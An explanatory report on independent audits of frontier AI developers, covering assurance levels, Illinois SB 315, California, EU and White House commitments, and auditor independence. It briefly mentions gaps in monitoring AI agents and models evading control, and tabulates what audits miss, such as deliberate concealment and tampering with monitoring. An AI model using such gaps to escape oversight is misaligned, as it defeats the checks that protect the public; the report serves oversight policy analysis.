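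Outside researchers had deep access for METR's October 2026 review at OpenAI and found gaps in how the company monitored its own AI agents.

Governments also test models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Its evaluators look for risks to national security and can work in classified environments. They can therefore use weapons information that a private auditor would never see, but their detailed results are unlikely to be made public.

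Outside testers often have little time, sometimes a week or less, and some receive money from the developers whose models they test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) reports that developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. When a test involves non-public information, the developer can strongly influence its timing, its scope and what the tester publishes.

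### Confirming a result and testing independently

"Independently verified" can mean that an outsider confirmed the developer's own test or ran a different one. For example, a developer might claim that model M gives harmful answers to fewer than 1 in 100 requests for help breaking into someone's account. To confirm the result, an auditor would check that the developer drew its 299 requests at random, that the raters followed their instructions, and that nobody left out a failed attempt. To test the claim independently, the auditor would draw new requests, hire other raters and perhaps choose a different scoring rule.

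Confirming a developer's results can expose a false or selective report, but the auditor usually still relies on the developer's choice of test. If M helps with one in ten requests framed as fiction, and the developer's pool contains no such requests, an auditor can confirm every step and still miss the problem. An independent tester might think to try them. But independent testers usually know the model less well and have less computing power, so they may fail to bring out a dangerous ability that the developer has already seen. A reassuring result from a week of outside testing can therefore be weaker evidence than a well-documented internal test that somebody has checked.

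In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum said that one purpose of its members' outside assessments was to confirm the developers' own claims. OpenAI says that some of its external testers run their own tests on early versions of a model, while others review OpenAI's methods and evidence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do both, and to be free to choose their own measures instead of only validating the ones a company has picked.

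### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how far to rely on a result. Each level includes the access granted at the previous one.

| Level | Time | What the auditor gets | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
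| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, raw reasoning, control of the filters, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documentation | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | Some access to model internals, samples of training logs, interviews with staff | Negligence; selective reporting; gaps between policy and practice | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
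| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, the training data, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised chips |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

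At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's internal tests and uses statistical comparisons like those in the previous section to check that customers are using the model that was tested. But the auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them. If a developer recognised the auditor's requests and altered its answers, as Meta altered what Japanese regulators found in their searches, the auditor might well miss it.

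Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest. An auditor might find that a company's main product is well controlled and never see an internal version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. A company might also protect its public service but leave its model weights poorly guarded. Findings also go out of date, so an audit report should state the conditions under which its findings hold, and it should expire when those conditions change.

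"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A week of testing before release is short even for AAL-1. METR's new access at Anthropic sounds closer to AAL-2, though the level would depend on what the team examines and for how long.

The estimated cost is $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. Brundage and colleagues call these figures very uncertain.

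Most of the cryptographic and hardware methods described earlier belong to the top two levels. AAL-3 requires records of computing use, with cryptographic evidence of where they came from. AAL-4 adds hardware attestation, which someone with physical access to a machine may be able to forge, so it also requires inspections and taking sample chips apart to look for tampering. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. That forecast looks optimistic if it covers cryptographic proofs of how a large model was trained, which are still far too slow.

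### What Illinois will require

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers when its governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit rule to any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets these conditions, whichever is later.

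The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the Act, not whether its models are safe. Section 10 requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

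The developer writes its own framework, which must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects unreleased weights. The Act doesn't set the danger thresholds, so a developer with lenient thresholds could follow its framework and receive a clean report.

Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. An auditor may therefore have to examine a claim such as "our model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent". The claim about model M and account break-ins would probably fall outside the audit, because breaking into one person's account is not a catastrophe under the Act.

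The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. The Act does not specify whether these materials include the model's weights. An auditor checking that the developer followed its own procedures might not need the weights, but one checking a claim about a dangerous ability might want to fine-tune the model.

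The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules, the company's internal controls, the audit's methods and the information reviewed. It must also name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of it, and send the copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but must normally describe what it removed and why. This requirement improves on METR's report on four developers, in which readers could not tell exactly where something was missing.

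Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million the first time a developer breaks the rules and $3 million each time after that. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest it is a negligible share. A company that weighed fines as Meta's staff did would have little to fear from these penalties, although it might still care about the publicity.

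A developer can instead comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that Illinois has recognised as equivalent, but the federal document must require independent audits. A voluntary promise would probably not qualify.

### California, Virginia and the European Union

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and inspired the laws in Illinois and New York. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes its approach as one in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims. SB 53 does not require a developer to hire an auditor. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California still has to strengthen the evaluation part of this approach, which suggests that companies are disclosing more than anyone can check.

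Two newer Californian measures deal with the auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a state commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend legislation, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. The Transparency Coalition is an advocacy group that helped lawmakers with the Illinois and California measures, so it has an interest in presenting them favourably.

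In Europe, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose systemic risks. But a developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The Code also doesn't define the "appropriate" access that evaluators should get.

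### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company should have four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
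2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

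The agreement originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor, set up the internal team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring one by signing a contract.

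The federal government's own testing is voluntary too, and its rules are secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for vetting models before release. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research organisation, objected that outsiders would not know who the evaluators were or what criteria they used, and would have to take the government's and the companies' word for the outcome. The government has good reasons to hide the test questions, but they don't explain keeping secret who runs the tests or which companies take part.

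In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release, and OpenAI was backing a federal bill called FRONTIER, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The accord signed two weeks later did not settle either matter. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and on legislation they said only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

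Microsoft, which is not among the six signatories, wants to go further. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, in addition to companies' own tests and assessments by qualified outsiders.

| Rule | Who needs an outside check | What it covers | Auditor's access | Who sees the results | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
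| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the Act's safety and disclosure rules | All materials reasonably necessary | The public, with redactions | Every year from 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Nobody | Developers disclose and government can verify | No auditor required | The public sees developers' disclosures | Since January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Standards for auditors and a register of them | Depends on the standards | Depends on the standards | Passed in 2026 |
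| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody | A study of licensing for auditors | None yet | None yet | Possible bill in early 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models may pose systemic risks | Evaluations of those risks | "Appropriate" | EU officials; the public may get a summary | Since August 2025 |
| White House accord | Six companies | Whether internal controls work | Not defined | A committee of the company's board | Hire by 31 December 2026 |

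The Illinois audit rules, Mascellino's account of the accord and the Transparency Coalition's summary of the state laws don't mention cryptographic proofs or secure hardware. An auditor could still ask the developer for a cryptographic commitment to the tested weights, which would take almost no effort and make it possible to check later whether the model had changed.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

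The Illinois Act lets a developer choose and pay its own auditor. The payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other, but a developer that dislikes the result can hire a different auditor the following year. An audit firm that charged five developers $1 million each would lose a fifth of this income if one of them left over a critical report. The audit rules also don't limit how long a developer can keep the same auditor, or how soon the auditor's staff can take jobs with the developer.

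Companies have long paid their own financial auditors, and investors still find the audits useful. The Transparency Coalition argues that accounting firms stake their reputations on each report, and gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's false accounts. However, this risk did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving them.

Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards, including waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. For AAL-3, they say someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. They also want research into other ways of paying auditors that might make them less dependent on their clients at levels below AAL-3.

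"Independent" has no agreed meaning. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord does not define it or say who is qualified to be an auditor or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a company's safety controls, for example, could later be hired to judge them. The gap is real, although Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements. Even the Illinois Act, which bars a financial interest, leaves the term out of its list of definitions, so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count.

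The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets a clearer standard. Under that standard, developers should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or pay it according to what it finds. The evaluator should have full control over what it writes and disclose its methods, its access and the terms of the agreement. To meet the standard, a consulting company such as Accenture would have to show that it did no other significant business with Anthropic. Anthropic also includes independence in its own conditions and says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

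### Shared beliefs and scarce expertise

Ideology, as well as money, could bias evaluators. Critics accuse some evaluators of ideological ties to the developers, often through effective altruism, a movement whose supporters have funded much research on AI risk. Evaluators who share a developer's outlook might trust it too readily, or concentrate on catastrophes and neglect more ordinary harms, such as discrimination against job applicants.

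People move between these organisations. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and two more Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety research. This doesn't show that their work was biased, and a rule against hiring anyone with such connections would exclude many of the people who understand the models best. It seems more practical to use several evaluators with different backgrounds and publish their disagreements, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends. An auditor's beliefs also matter less when the test has a fixed scoring rule and other people can repeat it.

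There may be too few qualified auditors to be so selective. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that models are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Desai adds that the work requires the expertise of both technical evaluators, who know how models behave and how people attack them, and traditional auditors, who know how to examine internal controls and supporting evidence. Few firms are likely to be strong in both, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists for parts of the work.

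Licensing could ease or worsen the shortage, depending on the requirements for registration. A register like California's may keep out firms that know little about AI, and it gives customers a way to check whom they are dealing with. It could also keep out small research groups that can't afford the paperwork, although such groups have found many of the known faults in models.

### When a weak audit helps the company

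In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether arrangements such as Anthropic's will produce meaningful oversight. One fear is that an undemanding audit will protect the company more than the public. A developer could agree to a narrow audit that leaves out its riskiest system, then advertise the favourable result. Desai warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement.

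The Illinois Act could give a company a further advantage, because its ban on misleading statements does not cover reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer accused of exaggerating could cite a clean audit as evidence that it had reason to believe what it said, so a careless audit might make the developer harder to punish than no audit would.

But the Act makes a weak audit easier to recognise, because the report has to describe the auditor's methods and the information the auditor reviewed. If the auditor read policies and interviewed managers but never queried a model, a careful reader should be able to tell, unless the developer has grounds to redact it. The attorney general would also have a signed list of any violations the auditor found. Without the audit, the state would depend much more on the developer's own account and on whistleblowers.

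To guard against box-ticking, Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. They also propose a body to supervise the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. At AAL-3, a supervisory body would receive the unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself.

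Supervision of auditors would not ensure that companies fix the problems auditors find. The Belfer Center's study found specific public responses to only a small share of serious findings. The White House accord makes a committee of the company's own board responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed. The Illinois Act requires the auditor to recommend improvements to compliance but does not expressly require the developer to adopt them.
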